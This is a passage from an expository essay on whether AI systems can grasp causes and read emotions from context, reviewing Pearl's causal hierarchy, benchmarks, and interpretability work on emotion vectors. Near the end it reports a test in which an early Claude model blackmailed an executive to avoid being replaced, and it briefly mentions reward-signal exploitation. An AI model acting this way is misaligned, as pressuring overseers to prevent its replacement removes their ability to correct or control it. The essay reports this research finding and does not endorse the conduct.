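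Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's view that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize kept to that view in September, calling Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation. But it repeated its warning from the launch that mastering the games would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that there was not enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

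The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, reached a similar verdict in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He called the model impressive and felt vindicated because it built symbolic models of the games, as he had long argued AI systems would need to do. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize plans a fourth test for early 2027, on tasks that require new ideas.

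Several parts of redefining context are easier in the games than in life. The same action in the same state always has the same result, and nothing changes while the player thinks. Somebody has checked that every level can be solved, and the game shows when the player has solved it. The player also knows from the first move that the rules are unfamiliar and need working out, while the neighbour on Anna's stairs had no such warning.

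## Cause and effect

A player can learn what a key does in an unfamiliar game by pressing it, but a system trained only on records of old games cannot experiment in this way. Some critics conclude that a machine cannot learn about causes from records. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, expressed this argument mathematically, and other researchers later developed it into a theorem. The theorem is sound, so the dispute is over whether trained systems learn only from the kind of data it describes.

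### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about causes into three levels:

- **Seeing:** What does one thing tell me about another? For example, how often do patients who take a drug recover? In symbols, this is P(Y | X).
- **Doing:** What will happen if I change something? This is P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that somebody sets X from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take.
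- **Imagining:** What would have happened if things had been different? For example, would my headache have gone away without the aspirin?

Answering a question at one level generally requires information from that level or a higher one. Two simple models show why. Let X be 1 if a patient takes a drug and Y be 1 if the patient recovers.

In model A, the drug works. Half of the patients take it (X = 1), for reasons unrelated to their health, and the outcome Y equals X with probability 0.8. In model B, the drug has no effect. A hidden fair coin U determines whether a patient is in good health. All patients in good health take the drug and no others do, so X always equals U. Y equals U with probability 0.8.

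Both models produce the same records. In each, 40% of patients take the drug and recover, 10% take it and don't recover, 10% recover without it, and 40% do neither. A million more records would not help to tell the models apart. But suppose a doctor now gives the drug to everyone. In model A, 80% recover. In model B, the doctor has changed X but not U, so half the patients are still in poor health:

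P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = ½ · 0.8 + ½ · 0.2 = 0.5

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients who took the drug | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Recovery among patients who did not | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Recovery if everyone has to take it | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Recovery if nobody can take it | 0.2 | 0.5 |

An experiment would settle which model is right, but experiments have a similar limit. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which half the treated patients survive, and so do half the untreated patients. The treatment may have no effect on anyone, or half the patients may survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. The trial gives the same result either way, so it can't show whether a treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment.

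Bareinboim and colleagues proved that such cases are the rule. For any causal model, some other model agrees with it about everything one could observe but disagrees about the effect of an intervention. Similarly, knowing the effects of every intervention doesn't determine what would have happened had things been different, except in models so rare that one picked at random has zero probability of being among them. Neither a faster computer nor a larger sample of the same kind of data gets round this result, because it concerns what the data can determine, whereas the claim that learning human-like behaviour is intractable concerns computing time.

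An assumption about causes can get round it, however. In another of their examples, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease, and the effect of a drug depends on it:

| Survival | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant patients (25%) | 100% | 70% |
| Other patients (75%) | 0% | 30% |

Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. So in the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. The drug looks excellent, but if a health official gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody got it. Now suppose a researcher has records of resistance and knows that nothing else affects both who gets the drug and who survives. The researcher can then work out the effect of the official's policy without trying it:

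P(survive | do(drug)) = Σ P(survive | drug, r) · P(r) = 1 · 0.25 + 0 · 0.75 = 0.25

The sum runs over the two values of r, resistant and not resistant. The researcher can get the numbers in this formula from the records, but has to learn from another source that resistance is the only common influence.

### The background of a causal claim

"The drug saves lives" is true only of resistant patients. Most causal claims also depend on background conditions. Striking a match lights it if the match is dry and there is oxygen, but people rarely mention these conditions because they usually hold. The doctors' prescribing habits are another background condition. The records are a good guide to who will survive as long as those habits last, but they become dangerously misleading when the official overrides the doctors.

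Pearl argues that a machine trained in one environment can be expected to do well in another only if someone can identify what has changed, and that correlations are not enough for this. In *Racing for Cause* (Sandusky, 2024), the machine learning researcher Dhanya Sridhar describes a cause as a relationship that stays the same however the rest of the system changes. Someone who knows which relationships are causal therefore knows what will carry over into a new context.

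Explanations depend on the background too. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Joseph Halpern and Pearl define the cause of an event relative to a causal model and a context (the values of the background variables). They define an explanation relative to the contexts a person considers possible. The neighbour on Anna's stairs at first considered only contexts in which Ben was late for an ordinary visit, where his lateness explained the strain in Anna's voice. The explanation changed once the neighbour considered a surprise party possible.

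In 2020 the philosopher Ragnar Fjelland gave a darker example, from the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist has a waiting room full of patients with nightmares, suicidal thoughts and a fear that people are watching them and will hurt them. He listens carefully to each one, but they all get worse. Then we learn that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp and his patients are prisoners there.

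Someone who learns this has to add a new variable, because a model of the patients' symptoms, histories and treatments would not have included the camp. Pearl's methods can draw conclusions from a causal model once somebody has chosen its variables, but they help much less with noticing that an important one is missing. A machine could apply his mathematics perfectly and still leave out the office's location. This is Dreyfus's problem of relevance, which a causal model does not solve.

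### The charge of causal blindness

Pearl wrote in 2018 that the three levels explain why "statistics-based machine learning systems" cannot reason about actions, experiments and explanations. He said that no learning machine of the time could answer a question about an intervention it had not met before, such as "What if we ban cigarettes?" He argued that a system that optimises any property of observed data, whichever property is chosen, stays at the level of seeing. If this is right, it gives step 2 of the critics' argument a mathematical basis. The data would represent correlations but not the causes that determine what happens when the context changes.

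Fokoué (2026) likewise argues in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that nearly all language models are provably limited to the first level because they learn only from observational data. He thinks that when they seem to reason about causes, they are reproducing regularities in their training data. He blames this "causal blindness" for their well-known tendencies to state falsehoods confidently, exploit flaws in the reward signal used in training, and fail when conditions change.

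The diagnosis fits the last of these best. Fokoué mentions classifiers of chest X-rays that relied on hospital watermarks, which were correlated with disease in the training data. Such a classifier has learned something true about one set of hospitals that may be false elsewhere. The diagnosis fits falsehoods less well. A model can be wrong about where a person was born without any confusion about causes, because the question is about a fact and involves no intervention.

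Fokoué also offers a theorem that, roughly, a predictor will fail in some environments if it relies on features whose link with the outcome varies between them, but not if it relies only on features with a stable link. This follows almost directly from how he defines the two kinds of feature. It does not show that training cannot find the stable ones, and one remedy he recommends is a training method that compares data from several environments and keeps the features that predict equally well in all of them.

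Fjelland agreed with Pearl that computers could not answer causal questions, but disagreed about why. Pearl and his co-author Dana Mackenzie thought computers lacked a model of reality. Fjelland replied that nobody has such a model, and that computers cannot answer causal questions because they have no bodies and so are not in the world. A physicist finds out whether A causes B by taking control of A, which involves moving around and handling instruments. His example of what goes wrong without causal knowledge was Google's attempt to track flu from people's searches. In 2013 the system's estimate of doctor visits for flu-like illness was double the official figure, probably because the system had partly learned to detect winter.

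The flu example shows the danger of relying on correlations, but it does not show that a system needs a body to avoid that danger. The important feature of the two drug models is that somebody sets X independently of U, and a program does the same kind of thing when it sends half of a website's visitors to a new page at random. Fjelland's evidence about conversation is also out of date. He had talked to Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot of the period, which called one of his questions dumb and could not explain why. Current language models can easily give such explanations.

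### Bishop's objection to any computer

Mark Bishop, a computer scientist at Goldsmiths, University of London, thinks Pearl's remedy would fail too. Bishop (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It*, calls the mathematics of causation a huge advance and mentions a 2019 DeepMind network that learned to solve problems with causal structure. But he holds that computation alone cannot produce understanding, so a computer that reasons about causes would still understand nothing. He gives three arguments for this.

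The first is John Searle's Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rule book in English. People pass him stories and questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he produces answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of the Chinese, and he argues that a computer does nothing more than he did. Some critics answer that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese, though the man does not.

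The next argument, from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system covering basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that this statement is true, so no such system captures their understanding. But they can see this only if they know that the system is consistent, and it is not clear that they know this about a system that describes their own reasoning. Bishop acknowledges that the argument has many critics, though he quotes a remark that logicians do not all agree on where the fallacy lies.

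Bishop's own argument is about feeling. When a program runs on a known input, it passes through a fixed series of states. One can pair each state with a successive reading of a counter or a successive physical state of a rock. If running the program were enough to produce a feeling, the rock would have the same feeling, which Bishop finds absurd. An obvious reply is that the program would have behaved differently given a different input, and nothing in the pairing makes this true of the rock. In Pearl's terms, the rock does not match the program's counterfactuals. Bishop has argued elsewhere that this difference cannot matter to consciousness.

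Even if these arguments succeeded, none would show that a machine must get causal questions wrong. Searle stipulates that his room gives perfect answers, so a machine like it would answer every causal question correctly. Bishop's argument about the rock does not concern performance either. Only Gödel's theorem concerns what a computer can do, and there it applies to mathematical proof, not cause and effect. Yet Bishop predicts that without genuine understanding, machines will remain unable to carry knowledge smoothly from one domain to another. His example is Apple's assistant Siri, which did not detect anything odd about buying a litre of books. That prediction has failed, as has Landgrebe and Smith's similar one that AI would stay narrow. His arguments may still be right about understanding in the sense that requires experience.

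### Learning to experiment by reading

The hierarchy limits what a learner can conclude from observations, but not all the data that a system receives passively is observational. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the data in a scientific paper are experimental even for someone who only reads it. The internet contains many reports of people changing something and seeing what happened, from clinical trials to accounts of fixing a computer. One sentence reporting that doctors gave the drug to a random half of the patients, and that 80% of those who received it recovered, would be enough to distinguish model A from model B.

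That sentence contains information about an intervention on patients, even though predicting its next word is a matter of association between words, as Fokoué says. His argument fails because it draws a conclusion about the content of the data from the form of the training objective.

Critics can object that a model which has read about experiments can only recite their results, so Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a system that only watches experiments can learn to carry out new ones. Their artificial world had five variables, A to E. In each episode, a random diagram determined which variables affected which, and how strongly. An expert program set each variable in turn to determine its effects, then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose the best action. A transformer learned to imitate the expert from recordings and could not act during training.

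D never affected E in training, even indirectly, but had the strongest influence on E in the tests. A system that had only memorised which variables matter would have ignored D. The transformer set each variable in turn, found the new link and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than simple shortcuts did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or relying on correlations alone. It could not find and use the link when the tests only let it observe the variables, without setting them.

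In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which. The transformer learned to experiment on just those five, including in combinations that were new to it. This is a real but limited form of adapting to a new context, because the transformer was given the cue and did not have to work out for itself which variables mattered.

Explanations affected how agents generalised. In another world, an object could stand out by its colour, shape or texture, and the agent had to find out by experiment which of these earned a reward. In one set of training data, the rewarded object always stood out in all three ways, so agents could not tell from the rewards which one mattered. Yet agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. This is relevant to language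 models because people often explain why things happen when they write.

Finally, the researchers gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features mattered. Chinchilla could experiment and choose correctly when the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the result shows only what the model could do with a good prompt.

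These results are consistent with the theorem, because the recordings included interventions and the systems carried out more of them in the tests. The systems learned from passive data how to get the data they lacked. This counters Pearl's claim that training on passive data cannot teach a machine to reason about experiments, at least for worlds with a few variables and no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues add that learning by acting is probably still better.

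Developers now also train models by letting them act. A model that writes a program, runs it and gets an error message has intervened and seen the result. Bareinboim and colleagues give reinforcement learning as an example of learning at the level of doing. The premise that current language models learn only from observations is therefore false, because the text they learn from describes interventions and their later training often includes interventions of their own.

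Pearl's position had moved closer to this by 2020. In his blog post that year, *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, he still called learning from data alone a bad strategy. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that babies learn about causes before they have any theories, presumably from data that include the effects of their own and other people's interventions. Pearl answered that a baby starts with a richer inborn template for organising experience than a chimpanzee does. Bengio agreed, and said he would call the template an inductive bias. Pearl allowed that a researcher might discover it from "invariant features of the data". They still differed, mainly about how a machine should acquire the template.

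### What adapting well requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in two theorems that an agent which adapts well enough to a large set of changes in distribution must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The better the agent adapts, the more accurate the model, and for a perfect agent it is exact.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

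- The agent makes a decision whose payoff depends on other variables, but the decision does not affect those variables. Betting on a patient's recovery fits this, while treating the patient does not.
- The changes are interventions on those variables, and the agent has information about which change has occurred.
- No single decision is best under every change.
- Under every change in the set, the agent's payoff falls short of the best possible payoff by no more than a fixed amount.

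The drug models show how choices can reveal a causal model. Suppose an agent hears that everyone will now receive the drug. It can take a fixed sum, or a bet that pays £1 if a given patient recovers. The bet is worth 80p in model A and 50p in model B. An agent that relied on the old correlation would value it at 80p in both, so in model B it would turn down a certain 70p for a bet worth 50p. An agent that avoids such losses has to switch to the fixed sum at 80p in model A and at 50p in model B, so an observer could use its choices to tell which model applies. Richens and Everitt's proof uses a similar idea. It varies the mixture of changes and finds the point at which the agent's best decision switches. They also used the method in simulations to recover causal structure from an agent's choices.

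The result supports Pearl's claim that good adaptation requires causal knowledge, not just correlations. But it undermines his claim that people must build this knowledge in. If training on many environments produces an agent that adapts well, the agent already has a causal model. Richens and Everitt conclude that training across many domains gives a system an incentive to learn one.

Language models may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. A language model that copes with some changes but fails on others may have only part of the causal model. In the theorem, "learned" means only that an observer could work out the causal model from the agent's choices. The agent may not be able to use that knowledge for other purposes, just as some language models had the layout of a grid in their internal vectors but could not answer questions about it. The theorem also takes the variables as fixed, so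 it does not cover the discovery that the psychiatrist's office is in a camp.

In 2025 Richens and Everitt, with David Abel and Alexis Bellot, published a sequel, *General Agents Contain World Models*, about agents that act over many steps, so that their decisions do affect what happens next. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can observe, that the rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The sequel proves that if such an agent can pursue a wide range of multi-stage goals with a success rate close to the best possible, its choices contain a model of what each action does. The longer the goals the agent can handle, the more accurate the model must be.

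One can extract the model by having the agent choose between pairs of goals. For example, if a key sometimes opens a door, the agent can aim for the door to open either at most 60 times in 100 attempts or more than 60 times. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome. Repeating the choice with other numbers shows roughly how often the key works, because the agent switches goals near that rate. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not contain such a model.

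These conditions fit ARC's games fairly well, since the games have fixed rules and reward planning over many moves, but much less well in open-ended life, where the rules change and nobody can observe the whole state. The sequel also concerns only the effects of actions, so an agent could meet its standard and still be unable to say what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment.

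### Recalled causes and invented variables

A test of causal reasoning has to separate knowing a causal fact from working one out. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. The model had the variables' names but no measurements, and it was right 97% of the time. This shows that it had learned what people know about such variables. That knowledge is useful, because researchers need it to draw causal conclusions from records. But the result is little evidence of how the model would handle causes that nobody has written about.

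Tests of that ability use letters or made-up names. Each question in Corr2Cause, published the same year by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, lists which of several lettered variables are correlated and under what conditions, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows. Language models did little better than chance. Further training on such questions helped, but performance fell again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. Critics expect this sort of failure from systems that learn surface patterns.

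In 2025 Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar found that OpenAI and DeepSeek models that reason before answering did much better on Corr2Cause than earlier models, and better still when a series of prompts broke the problem into stages. But most of the models tested on CounterBench, a 2025 test of Pearl's third level, scored close to chance. They were given the causal links between variables, often with nonsense names, and had to infer what would have happened if one variable had been different. A method that had them work through the links step by step and backtrack improved their scores considerably.

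Wu and colleagues asked models about unworkable plans in 2026 and found a different kind of gap, in which models sometimes failed to apply causal facts that they knew. With invented causes, however, the best models of late 2026 are far ahead of those tested in 2025, since they can work out the mechanics of ARC's unfamiliar games by acting. The games test whether a model can discover what its actions do. They don't directly test counterfactual questions or inference from correlations, so although CounterBench scores from 2025 may be out of date, success at the games doesn't show by how much.

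A test from developmental psychology combines acting with inference. Alison Gopnik, one of the researchers interviewed in Sandusky's article, studies how children learn about a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The children have to work out which objects are blickets. At first Gopnik and her colleagues moved the objects, but they soon found that the children wanted to try the objects on the box themselves.

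In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a text version of the blicket test in which the models could place any combination of objects on the box. Under one rule, any single blicket turned the box on, and under the other, it took two blickets together. The models usually worked out the first rule but often missed the second. Adults have the same bias, presumably because in most machines they know, each cause works alone. Young children, who have less experience of machines, are more open to the unusual rule.

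## Reading emotion from a situation

Other people can observe the effects of a feeling, but not the feeling itself. The neighbour on Anna's stairs had to infer what Anna felt from a strained voice, and at first mistook panic for annoyance. Emotion is hard for machines to recognise because the same outward sign can mean different things in different situations. Their answers are also hard to test, since often only the person with the feeling can confirm them.

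### The same face on different bodies

*Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* gives some results from a 2008 study in which Hillel Aviezer and colleagues put photographs of disgusted faces on bodies in various poses and asked people to name the emotion. When the body displayed anger, people called the disgusted face angry in 80% of trials. In a second experiment, they classed 80% of the disgusted faces as negative when the face was on a man holding soiled underwear, but none when it was on a bodybuilder showing off his muscles.

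Later work narrowed the finding. *Asymmetries of Influence* notes that the effect depended on how closely the two expressions resembled each other, and was largest for anger and smallest for fear. Some of the pictures also contained props, so posture was not the only clue. *A hierarchical model of social perception* tested whether posture changes how people see a face or only how they label it. Staring at one expression makes the next face look less like it. Posture had no influence on this aftereffect, though it again changed the labels people chose. People apparently process the face first and combine it with the body later.

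Expressions also vary between instances of the same emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions, and people judged the same photograph differently when they could also read the scenario. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in a large 2019 review. People scowl when angry more often than chance, but they also show anger in other ways and scowl for other reasons.

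This undermined software that classified emotions from faces alone. Suppose people are angry 5% of the time, and scowl in 30% of their angry moments and 5% of the rest. The probability that a scowling person is angry is then

(0.3 · 0.05) / (0.3 · 0.05 + 0.05 · 0.95) = 24%

If somebody has just insulted this person, and half of all people get angry when insulted, the starting probability of anger is 0.5 instead of 0.05, and the answer rises to 86%. A program given only the face must give the same answer in both cases, and training it on more photographs of faces would not help. If the human labellers also saw only faces, the program could match their labels perfectly and still be wrong about the feelings.

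Faces still provide some information about emotion. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes an experiment in which people in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos. Facial movements had largely the same meaning across these cultures, and viewers' average expressions predicted their average feelings about each video very well. But individuals varied a great deal, so a method that predicts an audience's average feelings may fail for a single viewer.

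Multiple-choice questions can exaggerate how much people can read from a face. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* discusses studies in which people from indigenous societies described expressions in their own words. They agreed with people elsewhere about how pleasant and how intense a feeling was, but not about which emotion it was. Knowing roughly how pleasant and intense a feeling is may be enough to pick the expected word from a short list.

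### Emotions as constructions

Barrett also argues for the stronger claim that the situation helps to produce the emotion itself. According to her theory of constructed emotion, the brain interprets vague signals from the body, such as a churning stomach, using past experience and the present situation. The same churning might become dread before an exam or excitement before a date. On this view, anger has no fixed signature in the face, body or brain, and people learn the concept from their culture and apply it to a varied set of episodes. The evidence that facial expressions have shared meanings across cultures counts against versions of the theory in which emotion concepts differ greatly between cultures.

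If Barrett is right, a system without a body could not have emotions in the way people do, because it lacks the signals from which people construct them. It might still recognise emotions in others, since a human observer has no direct access to another person's bodily signals either, and the neighbour could recognise Anna's panic without panicking. The neighbour has presumably panicked before, though, and can draw on that memory, whereas a language model has only other people's descriptions of their feelings and the situations that cause them. Those descriptions are extensive, and tests can measure how well a model that has learned from them recognises emotions.

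### Tests with an answer key

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores come from the studies that first validated the tests, whose participants were mostly university students.

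| What the test asks for | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective response to a bad situation | 78% | 52% |
| The emotion a situation would cause | 78% | 60% |
| The two emotions in a longer story | 85% | 67% |
| Helpful thoughts about one's own feelings at work | 86% | 56% |
| The best way to handle another person's feelings at work | 75% | 45% |
| Average | 81% | 56% |

One question reads "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work" and asks whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Relief is evidently the intended answer, since something unpleasant has ended.

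The researchers then had GPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. Human raters found 88% of its 105 scenarios clearly different from any of the originals. When 467 people took both versions of a test, they averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on GPT-4's. The gap was much larger on some individual tests: people scored 69% on the original and 93% on GPT-4's version of one, but 68% and 47% on another. GPT-4 could write plausible questions about emotion, but it could not reliably predict how hard people would find them.

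Because characters such as Alfonso are fictional, the makers of these tests rely on experts or psychological theories to fix the right answers. In the last test, a theory of conflict management determines when to give way, compromise, collaborate, compete or avoid the conflict, and each strategy is correct in four of the 20 questions. A high score therefore shows agreement with psychologists, whose theories were probably in the models' training data. Marking answers against a theory may partly explain why the average person scored only 45%, which would be strange if the test simply measured how well people get on with colleagues.

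The questions for the first three tests are also available online, so the models may have seen them in training. This is unlikely to fully explain their lead, because it was at least as large on the fourth test, whose questions are under copyright.

The more serious limitation is that each question supplies the context. If the unpleasant supervisor had promised Alfonso a promotion, he might feel regret instead, but the test-taker has no reason to consider this and no way to find out. Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that real conversations are often ambiguous and incomplete, and that the tests reflect Western norms.

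### Beliefs and intentions

What people feel often depends on what they believe. Anna panicked because she believed Ben was about to spoil his surprise. Psychologists call the ability to infer beliefs, intentions and other mental states theory of mind. In a typical test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the question is what someone who has seen only the label thinks is inside.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on several theory-of-mind abilities. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models got nearly all the false-belief questions right, and GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony. But GPT-4 did poorly at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. Llama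 2 did well on those questions, possibly only because it tended to treat speakers as ignorant.

Earlier models could fail when a familiar problem changed slightly. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that anyone could see the popcorn. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-3.5 often solved the original problems but failed to recognise that, after such a change, the character would no longer hold a false belief. It gave the answer to the original story, much as later models told people to walk to the car wash.

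Ullman's examples may since have entered the training data, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026). Models that reason before answering did better when the examples were changed. The researchers think these models find the right answer more reliably but have not acquired a new kind of social reasoning. But Ullman's criticism was about reliability under small changes, and that reliability improved.

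Models now do better than people in some tests. Adults who know where an object really is tend to overestimate how likely an uninformed person is to look there. In a study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 showed none of this bias, so it was not simply reproducing the typical human answer.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) required models to give others particular beliefs by planning and acting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at this than at answering questions. On false-belief tasks, its odds of success when acting were about an eighth of its odds when answering. GPT-5 did about equally well at both, and it outperformed the human participants overall on the tasks that required action. Being able to infer a belief therefore does not guarantee being able to use it, just as having a layout did not guarantee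 using it in the random-walk experiments.

### Conversations, cultures and changes of mind

Researchers can ask people what they feel instead of relying on a theory for the right answers. In *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), 11 American adults held 200 conversations with language models on subjects such as money, friends and hobbies. They could mark any turn where their mood shifted, choosing from 20 words for feelings. Eleven other models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then received the conversations one turn at a time and predicted the marks.

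The researchers scored the predictions using F1, which is 1 if a model predicts every mark and adds no others, and 0 if it gets none right. Ten of the eleven models scored between 0.13 and 0.14, and the other scored 0.11. Even with partial credit for similar feelings, the best score was 0.28. These scores are far below the 81% on the standard tests, even though the models were newer. But marking was optional, so a model also had to guess when somebody would choose to mark a feeling, and a human reader might find this hard too. Showing that the models read feelings less well than people do would require scores from people reading the same conversations.

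Lubrano and colleagues also had models predict which of two replies a participant would prefer. Opus 4.7 did best and was correct 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Five models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants. Mistral Large was best at judging whether a reply had particular qualities and whether the person wanted them, while Opus 4.7 was worst at judging what the person wanted. A single score for emotional intelligence would not show these differences.

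Culture is part of the context too. White lanterns suggest mourning to many people in East Asia, but may look tranquil or even festive elsewhere. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected scenarios of this kind in seven languages and had native speakers choose among 14 emotions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average on the text questions, at 47%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in English but only 30% in Japanese. Prompting in the local language did not always help. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, got 30% of the Japanese picture questions right with Japanese prompts and 44% with English ones.

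Dai and colleagues kept only scenarios for which three models had predicted different emotions in different languages, so the scores are weak evidence of how models handle ordinary situations. The right answer was decided by majority vote, so a native speaker with an unusual but sincere reaction would have been marked wrong. Still, the models' difficulty with Japanese suggests that training on large amounts of text teaches them some cultures' emotional associations more reliably than others'. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) similarly reports that recognising hidden emotions depends heavily on culture, because in some cultures people often leave feelings implicit.

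Feelings and beliefs also change during a conversation. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) generated dialogues with planned changes in what the speakers believed, wanted or felt. In one, Alex assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings, then learns that it needs 24 hours' notice. The models tested could usually identify what a speaker believed after such a change, but were much worse at identifying the earlier belief.

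To make sense of what somebody did before the change, a listener needs to remember what that person believed at the time. Otherwise, Alex's attempt to book a table for the same evening looks careless instead of mistaken. Nguyen and colleagues compare the models' weakness to a familiar one in people, in which new information interferes with memory of the old. They tested six small or older models, the best of which got 63% of all questions right, so the leading models of late 2026 may not share the weakness.

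### Emotion concepts inside models

Right answers alone do not show whether a model has interpreted the situation or merely reacted to emotional words, which matters on the internal-model account of understanding. Researchers at Anthropic investigated this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. They recorded its internal activity as it processed the stories and computed a vector for each emotion:

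emotion vector = average activity for that emotion − average activity across all emotions

After removing patterns that also occurred in neutral text, the researchers could measure how active each vector was in other texts. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is safe, or 8,000, which is life-threatening. The wording is equally cheerful in both versions, but the vector for "terrified" was much more active with the larger dose in the later layers of the network.

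In another test, a user described a marriage as going either well or badly, then mentioned an anniversary party in the same words each time. The later layers still reflected the difference when processing the description of the party. They also distinguished feeling an emotion from not feeling it, whereas early layers responded to the emotion word in much the same way in both cases.

*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) used 96 scenes written without emotional words. One describes a table set for two with cold coffee, where a man's photograph and a small urn sit across from a woman's seat. Keeman trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six small open models. The classifiers separated emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly, but were 1% to 7% worse at telling which of eight emotions a scene involved than they were with texts that contained emotional words. The drop was smaller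 in the larger models.

A word like "urn" is associated with grief, so removing the names of emotions does not remove every verbal clue. Keeman partly guarded against this by using three topics for each emotion, so that grief, for example, could follow a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. The Tylenol test is more convincing on this point, because only a number changes and the surrounding words suggest the wrong emotion. The two studies are strong evidence against the idea that models respond only to emotional vocabulary.

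Human ratings of emotions and Claude's emotion vectors both vary mainly from unpleasant to pleasant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports the same for two small open models.

But information inside a model does not always affect its answers much. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, suppressed emotion directions in two small Qwen models that were judging whether tweets were positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than after equally large changes in random directions. On film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and could have been due to chance.

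Sofroniew and colleagues found larger effects on behaviour. In one test scenario, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed an executive 22% of the time to avoid being replaced. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, while strengthening the "calm" vector made it less common.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) objects that these vectors may represent kinds of situation instead of emotions, since the two usually occur together. The vector for "terrified", for example, might represent danger. This hardly affects whether a model can read a situation, because the difficult part is recognising the danger in a cheerful message, but it matters much more for whether the model has anything like an emotion of its own.

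### Recognising an emotion and having one

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning that its representations of emotion concepts lead it to behave somewhat as a person with those emotions would. They stress that this does not imply that Claude feels anything. They also found no sign of a lasting mood in these representations, which track the emotion relevant to the text at that point, whether it is the user's, the assistant's or a story character's.

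In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg (2026) argues that even the functional comparison is only partly justified. Emotions change what people attend to, how fast they decide and what they are motivated to do. Claude's emotion vectors alter its output without causing these broader changes. Goldenberg adds that the pattern of brain activity for a human emotion varies, whereas Anthropic found a consistent pattern for each emotion in Claude. On Barrett's theory, this suggests that the vectors are closer to concepts of emotions than to emotions.

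The blackmail experiment shows that the vectors can affect what Claude does, but it does not settle the matter. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author and the assistant to a character it is writing. An author who decides that a character is desperate will also make the character act differently, but the author need not be desperate.

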